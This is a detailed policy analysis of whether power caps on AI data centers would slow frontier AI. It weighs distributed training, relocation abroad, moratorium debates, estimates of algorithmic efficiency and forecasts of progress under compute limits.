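If the sites train for 100 steps between exchanges, they send a hundredth of the data. Douillard, Rush, Donchev and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, also removed the need for every site to wait for the slowest. Their coordinator updates the model with whatever has arrived and gives more weight to sites that have processed more data. Sites can drop out, rejoin or use different generations of chips. In a simulation of 1.2 million chips that each failed about once a year, eight groups of chips spent 88 percent of their time on useful work, compared with 58 percent for a conventional system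 that could also drop failed machines.

*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) also reports training a model with 12 billion parameters across four regions of the United States, over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second, which ordinary connections between data centers can supply. Training was more than 20 times faster than it would have been with conventional synchronization over those links. In the paper's benchmark comparison, models trained with Decoupled DiLoCo averaged 64.1 percent and conventionally trained ones 64.4 percent.

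### What spreading out costs

These tests used models far smaller than those at the frontier, and the method becomes less efficient as developers add sites. According to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), going from one site to eight with DiLoCo is equivalent to cutting training compute by a factor of 1.5. Extrapolating to 10,000 sites gives a factor of about 6. If losses grow at this rate, a developer who split a run the size of GPT-6 Astra's among 20 MW sites would need about 20 of them, instead of the 11 needed without losses. The nine extra sites would cost nearly $7 billion, at $760 million each. Douillard and colleagues found almost no loss with eight groups of chips, so newer versions of the method may do better, but the largest model in their comparisons had 9 billion parameters.

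Other work in 2026 points to limits that researchers have yet to measure at scale. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* reports that exchanging updates in DiLoCo still takes a lot of bandwidth and suffers when one site is slow, and it proposes letting the copies agree only approximately. Reddy (2026), in *A Link Budget for Learning*, simulated the fiber connection. A tiny model trained to completion needed about 5 bits for each value in an update, while 1 bit was enough for a 70-million-parameter language model early in training. It is still unknown how much precision a language model needs late in training, when the remaining improvements are small.

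Reinforcement learning is easier to spread across sites than the initial training on text. Most of the work is running the model to produce attempts at a task. A site can do this with a slightly outdated copy of the model and send back only the attempts and their scores. The company Prime Intellect trained its INTELLECT-2 model this way with more than 800 computers around the world. As developers devote more of their training to reinforcement learning, a power cap on each site will restrict them less.

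Volunteers can train models without a large data center, though not at the frontier. About 20 participants, each with eight Nvidia B200 chips, trained Covenant-72B, a 72-billion-parameter model. Clark (2026), in *ImportAI 449*, thought it would have pleased users in 2023 or 2024. The participants' chips together would draw well under 1 MW. The run took about 5 × 10^23 operations, a thousandth as many as Grok 4's training. Epoch AI found that the compute used by such projects had grown about twentyfold a year since 2020, but doubts that they will catch up with the largest companies this decade.

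### Why companies still prefer one large site

Developers have good reasons to train at a single site if it can get enough power. Long-distance links add points of failure and complicate the software. Building in several states means getting permits and finding skilled workers in each one. A single site can also run any training method, including future ones that need constant communication between chips. Epoch AI therefore expects companies to build single sites of up to about 1 GW and to spread a run over several locations when it needs more than 10 GW.

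Their preference for large sites shows that a cap would burden them, and a 20 MW cap would burden them more than a 500 MW one. Spreading out would not hide them, however. The compute governance researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz told Transformer (*Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*) that only around a dozen companies own enough data centers to train frontier models, even across several locations. Officials could track those companies' chip purchases and fiber projects. A cap on the total power that each company controls would therefore be harder to avoid than a cap on each site. The federal bill takes a small step toward such a cap by counting connected sites under common control together, but a court might have to decide whether a fiber cable counts as a connection.

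### Singapore, Ireland and the Netherlands

A national limit leaves companies free to build abroad. Data centers of all kinds in the United States used 256 terawatt-hours in 2025, more than three times as much as China's, according to E&E News' *Data centers’ global power consumption jumps 17%*. Data centers worldwide used nearly 2 percent of all electricity, or somewhat under 600 terawatt-hours, so the United States accounted for a little under half. The American share of electricity used for AI alone is probably higher.

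Singapore is the clearest case of a country that limited data centers while its neighbors did not. It paused new ones from 2019 to 2022 over concerns about energy and land, and in 2023 it awarded only about 80 MW of new capacity to four applicants. Microsoft, Google and Amazon committed billions of dollars to sites in Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia, according to Asterisk's *Pausing isn't policy*. Much of the new capacity is just across the border. In Johor, the Malaysian state that faces Singapore, DayOne's Nusajaya site grew from 34,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024 to about 280,000 in January 2026, according to Epoch AI. That is as much computing capacity as Colossus 1 has, and it would need about 240 MW of IT power even with chips as efficient as those in Colossus 2. On the Indonesian island of Batam, a short ferry ride from Singapore, Oracle's site doubled to 84,000 H100-equivalents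 by April 2026.

Companies would have built some of these sites in Johor anyway, because the pause ended before the AI boom and Johor has cheaper land and more power than Singapore. But Singapore's limits did not keep the region from adding compute, and the Singaporean government has no say over how operators use the sites in Johor.

Ireland and the Netherlands restricted location more than total capacity. Ireland's grid operator stopped accepting new data centers around Dublin in the early 2020s and did not expect to resume until about 2028. Data centers' share of the country's metered electricity still rose from 14 percent in 2021 to 22 percent in 2024, because sites that already had contracts kept drawing more power. In February 2022 the Dutch government halted permits for data centers that covered more than 10 hectares and had connections of 70 MW or more. Meta abandoned a large campus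 planned for Zeewolde that year, and the government later confined such data centers to two northern municipalities. Neither country tried to limit AI, and a company could serve the same customers from elsewhere in the European Union's shared market.

The companies that went to Johor could take American chips with them, but the federal bill would ban exports of chips for AI data centers to countries without comparable laws. If officials could enforce the ban, new sites abroad would depend on non-American chips, chiefly Chinese ones, which do much less computation per watt. Without the ban, companies could use sites already being built abroad. Epoch AI projects that the Stargate site in the United Arab Emirates will reach 2 million H100-equivalents by early 2028, more than Colossus 2 has now.

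### A limit on the whole world

Under a worldwide cap, companies couldn't avoid the limit by moving to another country, although they could still get more computation from the same power with better chips. No government has proposed a worldwide cap in megawatts, and inspectors would have trouble checking compliance. By September 2026, Epoch AI's analysts had used satellite images and permits to find the sites of less than half the world's AI compute. The rest may be in smaller or less conspicuous buildings.

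Nat Purser of the advocacy group Public Knowledge, writing in Asterisk, compares such a limit to nuclear nonproliferation. States can control nuclear weapons because building them takes rare materials. A data center needs land, electricity, cooling, fiber and chips, and of these only the most advanced chips are scarce enough to control. A handful of companies design nearly all of them. A world limit would be easier to enforce if governments counted those chips as they left the factory and used power readings as a check.

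### The dispute over a moratorium

Purser shares many of Sanders's worries about AI but opposes the bill. Purser expects construction to move to places with weaker environmental rules, and the United States to lose the influence that comes with hosting the sites. Purser thinks the export ban is a poor remedy because it would make other countries' access to chips depend on American priorities such as union jobs, and would push them to develop their own chips. The bill would also cover ordinary cloud data centers, since some of them exceed 20 MW and use dense racks. Purser would prefer a government institute with the power to require tests of frontier models, stronger chip controls, and legal protection for whistleblowers.

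Free-market critics also object to the interference with investment. In *The Data Center Chessboard Has No Pause Button*, Depp (2026) argues that demand for computing survives a ban: "The facility simply goes elsewhere." Depp would have data centers pay the grid costs they cause and put down deposits to reserve capacity. Relocation becomes harder, though, as more places adopt limits. Depp reports that in August 2026 even Texas, a favorite destination for developers, froze approvals for data centers seeking grid connections until the state finished an audit.

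Some people who worry more about advanced AI than about electricity bills also oppose a moratorium. They fear that developers would keep improving their methods during a freeze and then switch on a lot of new hardware at once, which could cause a sudden jump in capability. A pause that held back only the leading companies would let their rivals catch up. They also think a campaign built on complaints about water and power could make AI safety a partisan cause and a treaty harder to reach.

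Supporters reply that a limit with gaps can still raise costs and buy time. The estimates above partly support this: a one-year freeze would delay frontier training by perhaps five to eight months, and a strict cap on each site could nearly double the hardware that a large training run needs. Companies worth hundreds of billions of dollars can afford the hardware, so the delay matters more. Both sides agree that a delay helps only if governments use it, for example to write safety rules or negotiate with China. The sponsors tried to ensure this by tying the end of the freeze to new laws. Purser thinks Congress could pass better laws without the freeze, and that the sponsors bundled AI safety with jobs, electricity prices and union labor in a way that makes action on any of them less likely.

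## Effective compute and how fast algorithms improve

Slower growth in training compute slows AI progress only if developers cannot make up the difference with better methods. By most estimates, the training compute needed for a given capability has fallen by a factor of between 2 and 20 each year. The compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year.

### What effective compute measures

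To describe the effect of training compute, researchers usually train models of several sizes with one method and plot a curve of performance against the number of operations used in training. Performance rises with compute, and on many measures each tenfold increase adds a similar amount. A better method reaches the same performance with less compute, which shifts the curve to the left. The size of that shift is the gain in algorithmic efficiency. Anson Ho of Epoch AI, who explains this definition in *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), prefers the term "software progress" because much of the gain may come from better training data rather than better algorithms.

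Suppose a model trained with 10^26 FLOP scores 60 on some scale, and each tenfold increase in compute adds 10 points. Researchers then find a method that is ten times as efficient.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Score with the old method | Score with the new method |
|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | 50 | 60 |
| 10^26 | 60 | 70 |
| 10^27 | 70 | 80 |

A developer who trains with 10^26 FLOP now gets a score of 70, which would have taken 10^27 FLOP with the old method. The developer's effective compute is therefore 10^27 FLOP, the actual training compute multiplied by the tenfold gain. A law that limited every training run to 10^26 FLOP would not have prevented this improvement. The example assumes that the new method helps equally at every scale. Some real methods help more in larger runs, which affects whether efficiency would keep rising under a cap.

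### Frontier progress and catch-up progress

Frontier progress is the improvement in the best model that can be trained with a given amount of compute, which in the example goes from a score of 60 to 70. Catch-up progress is the fall in the compute needed for a capability that some model already has. In the example, the compute needed for a score of 60 falls from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP. The two rates are equal in this simple picture, but in practice catch-up is faster because followers know that the goal is reachable and can often train on the outputs of the model they are trying to match.

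If a limit held every developer in the world to the same compute, new capabilities would arrive at the pace of frontier progress. If the limit had gaps, some developers could train larger models, and developers under the limit could then reproduce those models' capabilities at the pace of catch-up progress. For example, the Chinese company DeepSeek came close to OpenAI's o1 within months while using less training compute.

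Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, measured both kinds of progress. They collected the training compute and MMLU-Pro scores of 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. MMLU-Pro tests knowledge and reasoning in many subjects. Using a regression, they divided each score among training compute, release date, developer and a remainder specific to the model. The top score rose from 30 percent for Meta's Llama 2 70B to 85 percent for GPT-4.5, and the growth in compute was enough to explain the whole increase. In catch-up progress, by contrast, the compute needed to score 15 percent fell 50-fold among major developers and almost 8,000-fold with smaller developers included.

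The paper's figure for GPT-4.5's training compute, about 4 × 10^27 FLOP, is probably too high. It is eight times the estimate for Grok 4, and Epoch AI expects that GPT-4.5 cost slightly less to train than Grok 4. But even if GPT-4.5 used only 5 × 10^26 FLOP, growth in compute would still explain nearly 90 percent of the increase under the same regression. A bigger limitation is that the main analysis leaves out reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. When Mertens and colleagues added ten of these models, frontier progress depended less on compute, though compute was still the largest factor.

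Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, also found that newer methods did little to raise the best score reachable with a given amount of compute. Using older models, they fitted a curve for the best test scores at each level of compute used in pre-training, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. The curve still described newer models well on four of six benchmarks, but in mathematics the newer models kept moving beyond it.

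### How researchers estimate the rate

Researchers have to infer efficiency gains from released models because nobody retrains 2020 methods at 2026 scale. One approach is to pick a capability level, find the model that reached it with the least compute at each date, and draw a line through those models. The slope of the line is the rate of catch-up progress at that level.

Aaron Scher's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates how quickly the training compute needed to reach a given benchmark score falls. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns of catastrophe from advanced AI, published it. Scher combined Epoch AI's estimates of training compute for models from 2023 to 2025 with the models' scores on an index of widely used benchmarks. The median trend line showed compute requirements falling 16-fold a year, and a weighted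 average of the lines showed about 60-fold. Scher expected a 20-fold fall the following year, with an 80 percent interval of 2 to 200.

Each of these lines is based on only a few models, so one unusual model can change its slope a lot. Ho points out that one line implies a 30,000-fold gain in a year, which helps explain why Scher's average is so far above the median. In another case, OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after Grok 4, with similar performance and around a fifth of the training compute. At that pace, the training compute needed for the same performance would fall 244 million-fold in a year.

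The alternative is to assume a formula relating compute, date and performance and fit it to many models at once. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) did this in *Algorithmic progress in language models* for 231 models published between 2012 and 2023. They measured how well each model predicted the next word in standard text collections and assumed that methods improve exponentially with time. By their estimate, the compute needed for a given accuracy halved every 8.4 months, a gain of 2.7 times a year. The 95 percent interval was 4.5 to 14.3 months, or gains of 6.3 to 1.8 times a year.

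This result became the standard figure of "about three times a year", and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still gives its range as 2 to 6. But the data end in 2023 and cover only pre-training, and an update widened the interval to 1.5 to 64. The formula also assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any one time, which is clearly false. Parker Whitfill, who has worked on a separate estimate, argued that because of this, the true rate could be as much as nine times slower.

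A later study includes reasoning models. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 38 benchmarks into one capability scale and assumed that

C = k × ln(F) + b

where C is a model's capability score and F is its training compute. The constant k is how much capability rises with compute, and b is the quality of the methods. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for a fixed score falls by a factor of exp(Δb/k).

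They estimated k from three generations of Meta's Llama models, because Meta trained several sizes of each generation with the same recipe. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the gain was exp(0.297/0.168), or a factor of about 6 a year. The result depends heavily on k. The Llama 2 models alone would give a factor of 4 and the Llama 3.1 models a factor of 20, and the full range runs from 1 to 50.

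Better methods would have added about 0.3 points a year on this scale with training compute held fixed. The best models gained 0.55 points a year, so methods contributed a little over half. Mertens and colleagues attributed a much larger share of the gains to compute, and reasoning models probably explain much of the disagreement. Every model that set a new record on the scale after October 2024 was a reasoning model.

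Researchers get lower rates when they hold more of the training conditions constant. *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (Gundlach, 2026) analyzes a contest to train a language model to a fixed accuracy as fast as possible on eight H100 chips. The organizers fix the data and limit the model to about the size of the smallest version of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. Compared with GPT-2's original training, the contestants had cut the number of operations about 30-fold by 2026, or 1.6-fold a year. Counting better data and better use of it raises the gain to about 2.2-fold a year. Some of the contestants' tricks work only on this task, which inflates the estimate, but a small model also misses methods that help mainly in large runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), which Gundlach coauthored, implies gains of 1.6-fold a year for runs of about 10^18 FLOP and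 2.2-fold for runs of 10^23.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) averages four published estimates of how fast algorithms improve, which differ by an order of magnitude. The lowest implies a gain of about 10 percent a year and counts only improvements that help equally at every scale. The highest implies 3.2 times a year and is based on the falling price of running open models. For all training compute, including the stages after pre-training, Anson Ho's best guess is 10 times a year, with an 80 percent interval of 2 to 50. Ho warns that this number could change from one day to the next.

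| Estimate | What it measures | Gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | Operations needed for a fixed accuracy, with the same data and model size | 1.6 | Not given |
| Tadepalli | Weighted average of four estimates | 2.5 | 1.5 to 7.5 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Pre-training compute needed to predict text equally well | 2.7 | 1.8 to 6.3 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Training compute needed for a fixed capability, from the best models | 6 | 1 to 50 |
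| Anson Ho, Epoch AI, 2026 | Best guess for all training compute | 10 | 2 to 50 |
| Aaron Scher, MIRI | Training compute of the cheapest model at each level | 16 to 60 | 2 to 200 |

### Why the estimates differ

Some researchers count better data as algorithmic progress, while others hold data constant. DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years after GPT-2, so a gain of 10 times a year would make it about a million times as efficient. Ho doubts that changes in model design can explain a gain that large, since the two models are fairly similar. Over the same period, developers replaced raw web pages with filtered and machine-generated text aimed at the tasks they care about, and the largest developers now spend billions of dollars on data.

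Steven Byrnes, in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), breaks down one well-documented improvement. Andrej Karpathy's nanochat project matched GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for $73, while OpenAI had spent about $43,000 on GPT-2. Byrnes guesses that this 600-fold saving combines a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning algorithms, 2.5 from software tuned to the hardware and 8 from better data. Spread over seven years, the algorithms alone would cut the cost by a factor of 1.3 a year, and algorithms and data together by 1.7.

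Distillation raises the catch-up estimates in particular. In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one, which takes much less compute than learning the same things from raw text. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of the larger model's capabilities for 3 percent of its training compute. Estimates usually count only the compute for the small model. For example, Mertens and colleagues got their 50-fold fall from Minitron 4B, which Nvidia made by cutting down a larger model and distilling the original into what remained. Mertens and colleagues count about as much compute for it as the distillation alone would take.

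Distillation cannot advance the frontier in the same way. If the largest training run so far used 10^25 FLOP, distillation can reproduce that model's capabilities with less compute, but it does not produce a better model with 10^25 FLOP. A worldwide limit on training compute would therefore leave developers without a stronger model to learn from, while a limit on one country or on small sites would not.

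Post-training, the stage after pre-training, is another source of disagreement. The 2024 estimate excludes this stage, which includes the reinforcement learning that produces reasoning models. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* describes reasoning models as, on some benchmarks, an improvement as big as the Transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models. Developers rarely publish how much compute post-training takes, so estimates that include recent models may count its benefits but miss some of the compute it used. Reasoning models also use more compute for each answer, which training compute doesn't include.

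Finally, developers tune their models to popular tests, so a model can match an older one's score with less compute and still be worse at tasks outside the test. Ho thinks this should lower the estimates only modestly, because many of the gains carry over to other tasks.

If a limit applied to every developer, the relevant rate would include better data and post-training but exclude distillation from models larger than the limit allows. That rules out the highest catch-up figures, and Gundlach's 1.6 is too low because it leaves out data and post-training. A reasonable range is 3 to 10 times a year, with a lot of uncertainty on both sides.

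If algorithms kept improving at the same pace without growing compute, the third premise would fail for any rate in that range, because a limit on training compute could slow the growth of effective compute considerably but would not stop it. A freeze on data center power would eventually reduce the growth of training compute to the 1.4 times a year that better chips provide. With algorithmic gains of 3 to 10 times a year, effective compute would still grow 4 to 14 times a year, compared with 15 to 50 times without the freeze.

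### GPT-5 and GPT-4.5

OpenAI's 2025 models are the best-known case of capability rising without more training compute. Each earlier GPT generation had used roughly a hundred times the compute of the one before. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* estimates that GPT-5 would have needed 10^27 FLOP for pre-training if OpenAI had kept that pattern. Instead, OpenAI very likely trained GPT-5, released in August 2025, with less compute than GPT-4.5, released that February.

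Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes the drop to a change in post-training. Developers used to use about a hundred times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. In late 2024 they learned to scale up reinforcement learning for reasoning, which let them reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training. For example, a developer who would have spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training could match the result with $20 million and $2 million. OpenAI was under pressure from competitors and didn't have the time or spare compute to apply the new techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5, so it applied them to a smaller one.

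On the capability scale of Ho and colleagues, GPT-4.5 scores 2.09 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. OpenAI made this improvement in six months, with less training compute than it used for GPT-4.5. Based on Ho and colleagues' average value of k, the same improvement with unchanged methods would have needed about 28 times GPT-4.5's training compute. The values of k from the three generations of Llama models give multiples between 16 and about 100.

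Epoch AI found that most leading models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute. One of these models, OpenAI's o3, scores 0.91 points above GPT-4. With unchanged methods, that improvement would have taken about 225 times GPT-4's compute. Better methods must therefore have provided at least a 75-fold gain in about two years, or about 8-fold per year.

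Some of this was a one-time gain. Post-training used so little compute in 2024 that developers could multiply it many times without noticeably enlarging the whole run. Epoch AI expected post-training to become a large share of the total within about a year, after which further growth would take as much compute as growth in pre-training. OpenAI seems to have returned to larger runs with GPT-6 Astra.

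OpenAI also did not save compute overall. Epoch AI estimated that its spending on research compute, including experiments, rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5. A limit on the size of a single training run would not have prevented GPT-5, but a limit on OpenAI's total power might have delayed the experiments behind it.

### The human brain

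The human brain runs on about 20 watts, a millionth of the 20 MW threshold in the federal bill. Over thirty years it uses about 5 megawatt-hours, which a 20 MW site uses in 15 minutes. People learn languages, do mathematics and run companies on that much power, so human-level ability is physically possible without megawatts of power.

The brain may not need an enormous amount of computation either. In 2020 Joseph Carlsmith, then at the foundation Open Philanthropy, estimated that 10^15 operations per second would more likely than not be enough to match it, given the right software. Some of the methods Carlsmith considered gave figures a hundred times lower or higher. At 10^15 operations per second, thirty years of life would take about 10^24 operations, a twentieth of GPT-4's training compute. A 20 MW site with Nvidia's Blackwell chips could do that many in just over a day.

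The human brain is strong evidence against a permanent ceiling on capability, because it shows that far more efficient ways of learning exist. People hear and read perhaps a few hundred million words by adulthood, while developers train language models on trillions. But nobody knows how to write the brain's way of learning as a program, and we can't infer from the brain's existence when anyone will.

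The comparison also favors the brain in some ways. A newborn does not start from scratch, because evolution shaped the brain over hundreds of millions of years. Leaving that out is like counting the compute used to train a distilled model but not the larger model it learned from. The brain's hardware is also more efficient. Using Carlsmith's figure, it performs about forty times as many operations per joule as Colossus 2, so even ideal software would need about 800 watts of today's computing equipment to match one brain.

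The brain also doesn't show how much power an AI far beyond human ability would need. It might need many times more than a person does, so a power limit could delay that kind of AI even after human-level systems need little power. Byrnes expects a different kind of AI to replace language models eventually and to need very little compute to train. If that happens, the growth rates in this section will no longer show how much power a developer needs, because nearly all of them come from language models.

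## Whether algorithms keep improving when compute stops growing

Published estimates of algorithmic progress come from years in which AI developers' compute grew several-fold annually. Algorithms might improve more slowly without that growth, for two reasons. Some methods save more compute in larger training runs, so part of the measured progress came from scaling up and not from new ideas. Researchers also need compute to find and test new methods.

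### Methods that help more in larger runs

A scale-dependent improvement is a change of method whose benefit grows with compute. The best-studied case is the switch from the LSTM to the Transformer. The LSTM (long short-term memory), the leading design for language models before 2017, processes text one word at a time and carries forward a summary of what came before, while a Transformer can use every earlier word directly.

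For *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues at MIT trained small models of both designs on the same web text. They measured each model's loss, which is its average error in predicting the next word. No model can get its loss below a certain floor, because text is never fully predictable, and they put the floor at 1.9 for this text. The loss above the floor fell with training compute C as follows:

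Transformer: loss − 1.9 = 86.2 × C^(−0.093)

LSTM: loss − 1.9 = 39.7 × C^(−0.067)

The Transformer's loss falls faster than the LSTM's as compute grows because its exponent is larger. To get within 3.4 of the loss floor, the Transformer needed about 10^15 FLOP and the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much. To get within 2.5, the Transformer needed about 3 × 10^16 FLOP and the LSTM needed 29 times as much. By these formulas, every tenfold increase in the Transformer's compute multiplies its advantage over the LSTM by about 2.4.

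Most other improvements help about equally at every size. Gundlach and colleagues also trained a "retro" Transformer without the main refinements added since 2017. Its exponent was 0.089, almost the same as the modern version's, so the refinements did not help much more at one size than another. Together, all the changes since the LSTM gave a 7.9-fold saving, well below the 21.7-fold saving predicted by multiplying their separate gains.

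The paper identifies one more scale-dependent improvement, in how developers divide compute between model size and training data. In 2020 OpenAI researchers recommended using most of any added compute for a bigger model. In 2022 DeepMind researchers found that model size and data should grow in equal proportion, a rule known as Chinchilla scaling. The two recipes perform about the same at 10^20 FLOP, but the newer one saves a factor of 3.7 in compute at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP.

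Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for a notable model of 2023. They estimate that at this scale, algorithms had become 3,360 times as efficient since the LSTMs of 2012, a gain of 2.1 times a year. The switch to the Transformer accounts for a factor of 352, Chinchilla scaling for 3.7 and everything else for 2.6. Counted in doublings, the Transformer and Chinchilla scaling, which both depend on scale, provided 88 percent of the gain. For training runs of 10^16 FLOP, the gain over a decade might be only 20-fold, less than the improvement in chips over the same period.

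### What a limit on training compute would change

A limit on compute would stop the Transformer's savings from growing, but the existing savings would remain. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a developer that trains the same kind of Transformer every year with more compute. The developer's methods appear to improve by about 63 percent a year compared with LSTMs, but not at all compared with slightly older Transformers. Estimates that use an old model as the baseline count this growing gap as algorithmic progress, and that progress would stop if runs stopped getting larger.

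*Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, uses an earlier version of the MIT paper to estimate the size of this effect. With the actual growth in compute, algorithmic efficiency rose 21,400-fold between 2017 and 2025, doubling every 7 months (about 3.3-fold a year). If every run had stayed at 10^18 FLOP, efficiency would have risen 155-fold, doubling every 13 months (about 1.9-fold a year). Even the lower rate overstates progress after 2017, because most of the 155-fold gain came from the switch to Transformers, which developers can make only once.

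This would make a limit on training compute last longer than the usual estimates suggest. Forethought cites a proposed international agreement to prevent superintelligence, which would cap training runs at 10^24 FLOP. Its drafters assumed that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, so they also proposed restricting research on algorithms. They admitted that such restrictions are normally a bad idea. If much of the threefold fall came from larger training runs, the cap would remain effective for longer without them.

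However, researchers could still find some scale-dependent methods under a limit. Few companies can afford training runs above 10^26 FLOP, so researchers have probably not found every method that works at that size. A freeze at today's level would give them years to look. Forethought points out that scale-dependence generally makes past progress a less reliable guide to future progress, since nobody knows how many useful methods become available at each new scale.

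### How far to trust the extrapolation

The conclusions about large models are extrapolated from measurements of small ones. The MIT group did its final experiments in three days on eight older Nvidia chips. Epoch AI notes that the scaling runs used between 10^13 and 10^18 FLOP, and under 10^17 for the LSTMs, so reaching 10^23 means extending the curve by about five orders of magnitude. Over that range, a small error in an exponent produces a large error in the result. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the gap between the two exponents by 25 percent in either direction, the estimated 3,360-fold gain fell to 485-fold or rose to 35,860-fold.

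The paper's revisions also show how fragile these numbers are. Its earlier version put the Transformer's advantage at 6.3-fold for 10^15 FLOP and 26-fold for 3 × 10^16, close to the present figures, but extrapolated to a total gain of over 20,000-fold at 10^23 FLOP. The revised total is about a sixth of that, partly because the new version stops at a smaller scale.

The LSTM might also have performed better if it had been scaled more carefully. Researchers spent years learning how to scale Transformers well, and nobody has made a similar effort for LSTMs. A better scaling method could narrow the gap or change the exponent.

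Better data is a competing explanation for fast progress. Gundlach and colleagues did not test it, and their study ends in 2023, before reasoning models appeared. Anson Ho thinks that data and scale both matter, but that data better explains recent gains, which came without much growth in training compute. If he is right, a limit on training compute would slow progress less than the MIT results suggest, because developers could keep improving their data.

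Other findings suggest that the paper understates how much algorithmic savings depend on scale. Its totals use a constant twofold saving from mixture-of-experts models, which use only a few parts of the network for each word. Forethought cites two studies that found larger savings, 7-fold at 10^22 FLOP in one and 20-fold at 10^20 FLOP in the other, and in both the saving grew with compute. Reinforcement learning for reasoning may behave similarly, because it needs a model that already solves some of the problems, and small models stop improving much earlier than large ones. However, nobody has measured how its saving changes with scale.

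There is good evidence that some important methods depend on scale, but only weak evidence of how much of today's progress they explain. A rough halving of the rate of algorithmic progress, as in Forethought's calculation, is a reasonable guess for pre-training but little more than speculation for the later stages of training.

### What it costs to discover a method

Researchers also use compute to find new methods, so a power limit could slow discovery even where the methods themselves work at any scale. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates how much compute past discoveries have needed. Barnett, who works at MIRI, listed 36 pre-training innovations that Meta used in Llama 3 or DeepSeek used in DeepSeek-V3, or that inspired something in those models. For each one, Barnett used the original publication to add up the operations in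 its experiments and the speed of the hardware.

Many of the innovations took little compute to develop. Google researchers developed the Transformer with about 4 × 10^19 FLOP on one machine with eight chips. Nine of the 36 took almost no operations, because they were faster ways of doing the same arithmetic and needed only a short test. Some of these nine still required a lot of hardware. ZeRO, a technique for spreading a model's memory over many chips, needed hardware capable of about 50,000 trillion operations per second, or roughly 50 H100s.

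Barnett then considered two caps, one limiting total operations to the amount used to train GPT-2 and the other limiting hardware to eight H100 chips. Under either cap, researchers could still have found about half of the innovations on the list.

These caps are far tighter than any proposed power threshold. A server with eight H100s draws about 10 kilowatts, so the 20 MW in the federal bill could supply about 2,000 such servers. The 20 MW site described earlier would do the computation used to train GPT-2, on the order of 10^21 FLOP, in a few minutes.

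The compute needed to develop new algorithms is rising, however. Among innovations that needed a significant number of operations, that number grew by a factor of 2.5 a year, and the hardware requirement grew by a factor of 2.1 a year. If those trends continue, the median innovation in 2028 will need about 1,000 H100s and 10^24 FLOP. A 20 MW site with Blackwell chips could run more than 20 projects of that size at once, and each would take the equivalent of 30 hours of the whole site's time. Even if the owner kept upgrading the chips, the median project would outgrow the site in the mid-2030s.

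Barnett's totals understate the compute needed to discover new methods. They leave out failed experiments and count only the compute used in the publication that introduced a method, though developers usually use much more to check that it works in large models. Alex Paino, who helped pre-train GPT-4.5, has said that many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". The list also omits any methods that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have kept secret. But researchers with less compute would use it more carefully, so a cap might prevent fewer innovations than Barnett's count suggests.

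The count also gives every innovation equal weight. By the MIT estimates, the Transformer contributed more than all the others combined, and it was among those that took the least compute to find. But the original experiments showed only part of its value, which grew as developers scaled it up. Under a power limit that still allowed thousands of small experiments, researchers could invent something as important as the Transformer and be unable to tell how good it was.

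### Forecasts of progress under a slowdown

Two forecasting models estimate how much progress would slow. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) models the time horizon, a measure from the AI evaluation nonprofit METR. The time horizon is the length of software task, measured in hours of human work, that an AI agent completes with a 50% success rate. It doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025.

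The model has two parts. The time horizon depends on effective compute, and algorithms improve at a rate that depends on how much compute researchers have for experiments. New ideas get harder to find as algorithms improve, so steady progress takes steadily growing compute. If training compute and experiment compute grow at the same rate, then

growth of time horizon = c × growth of compute

where both growth rates are logarithmic and c is a constant. Halving the growth of compute therefore halves the growth of the time horizon. OpenAI's research compute and its models' time horizons grew at nearly the same rate from 2018 to 2025, so c is close to 1.

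We can use this to work out the effect of a cap that leaves only hardware gains. A seven-month doubling time means growth of about 3.3 times a year. If power is fixed and training runs get no longer, compute grows 1.4 times a year. The ratio of the logarithms, ln 1.4 / ln 3.3, is 0.28, so the doubling time rises from 7 months to about 25. The table shows how long agents would take to progress from tasks of one working day (8 hours) to one working month (167 hours), which is 4.4 doublings.

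| Growth of compute per year | Doubling time of task length | From one-day to one-month tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 3.3 times (2019 to 2025) | 7 months | 2.6 years |
| 1.8 times (half the growth) | 14 months | 5.1 years |
| 1.4 times (better chips only) | 25 months | 9 years |

Whitfill and colleagues applied the model to OpenAI's spending plans, in which compute grows more slowly after about 2028. In that projection, agents can complete one-month tasks in 2033 instead of 2029. If an agent must succeed 80 percent of the time, the delay is seven years.

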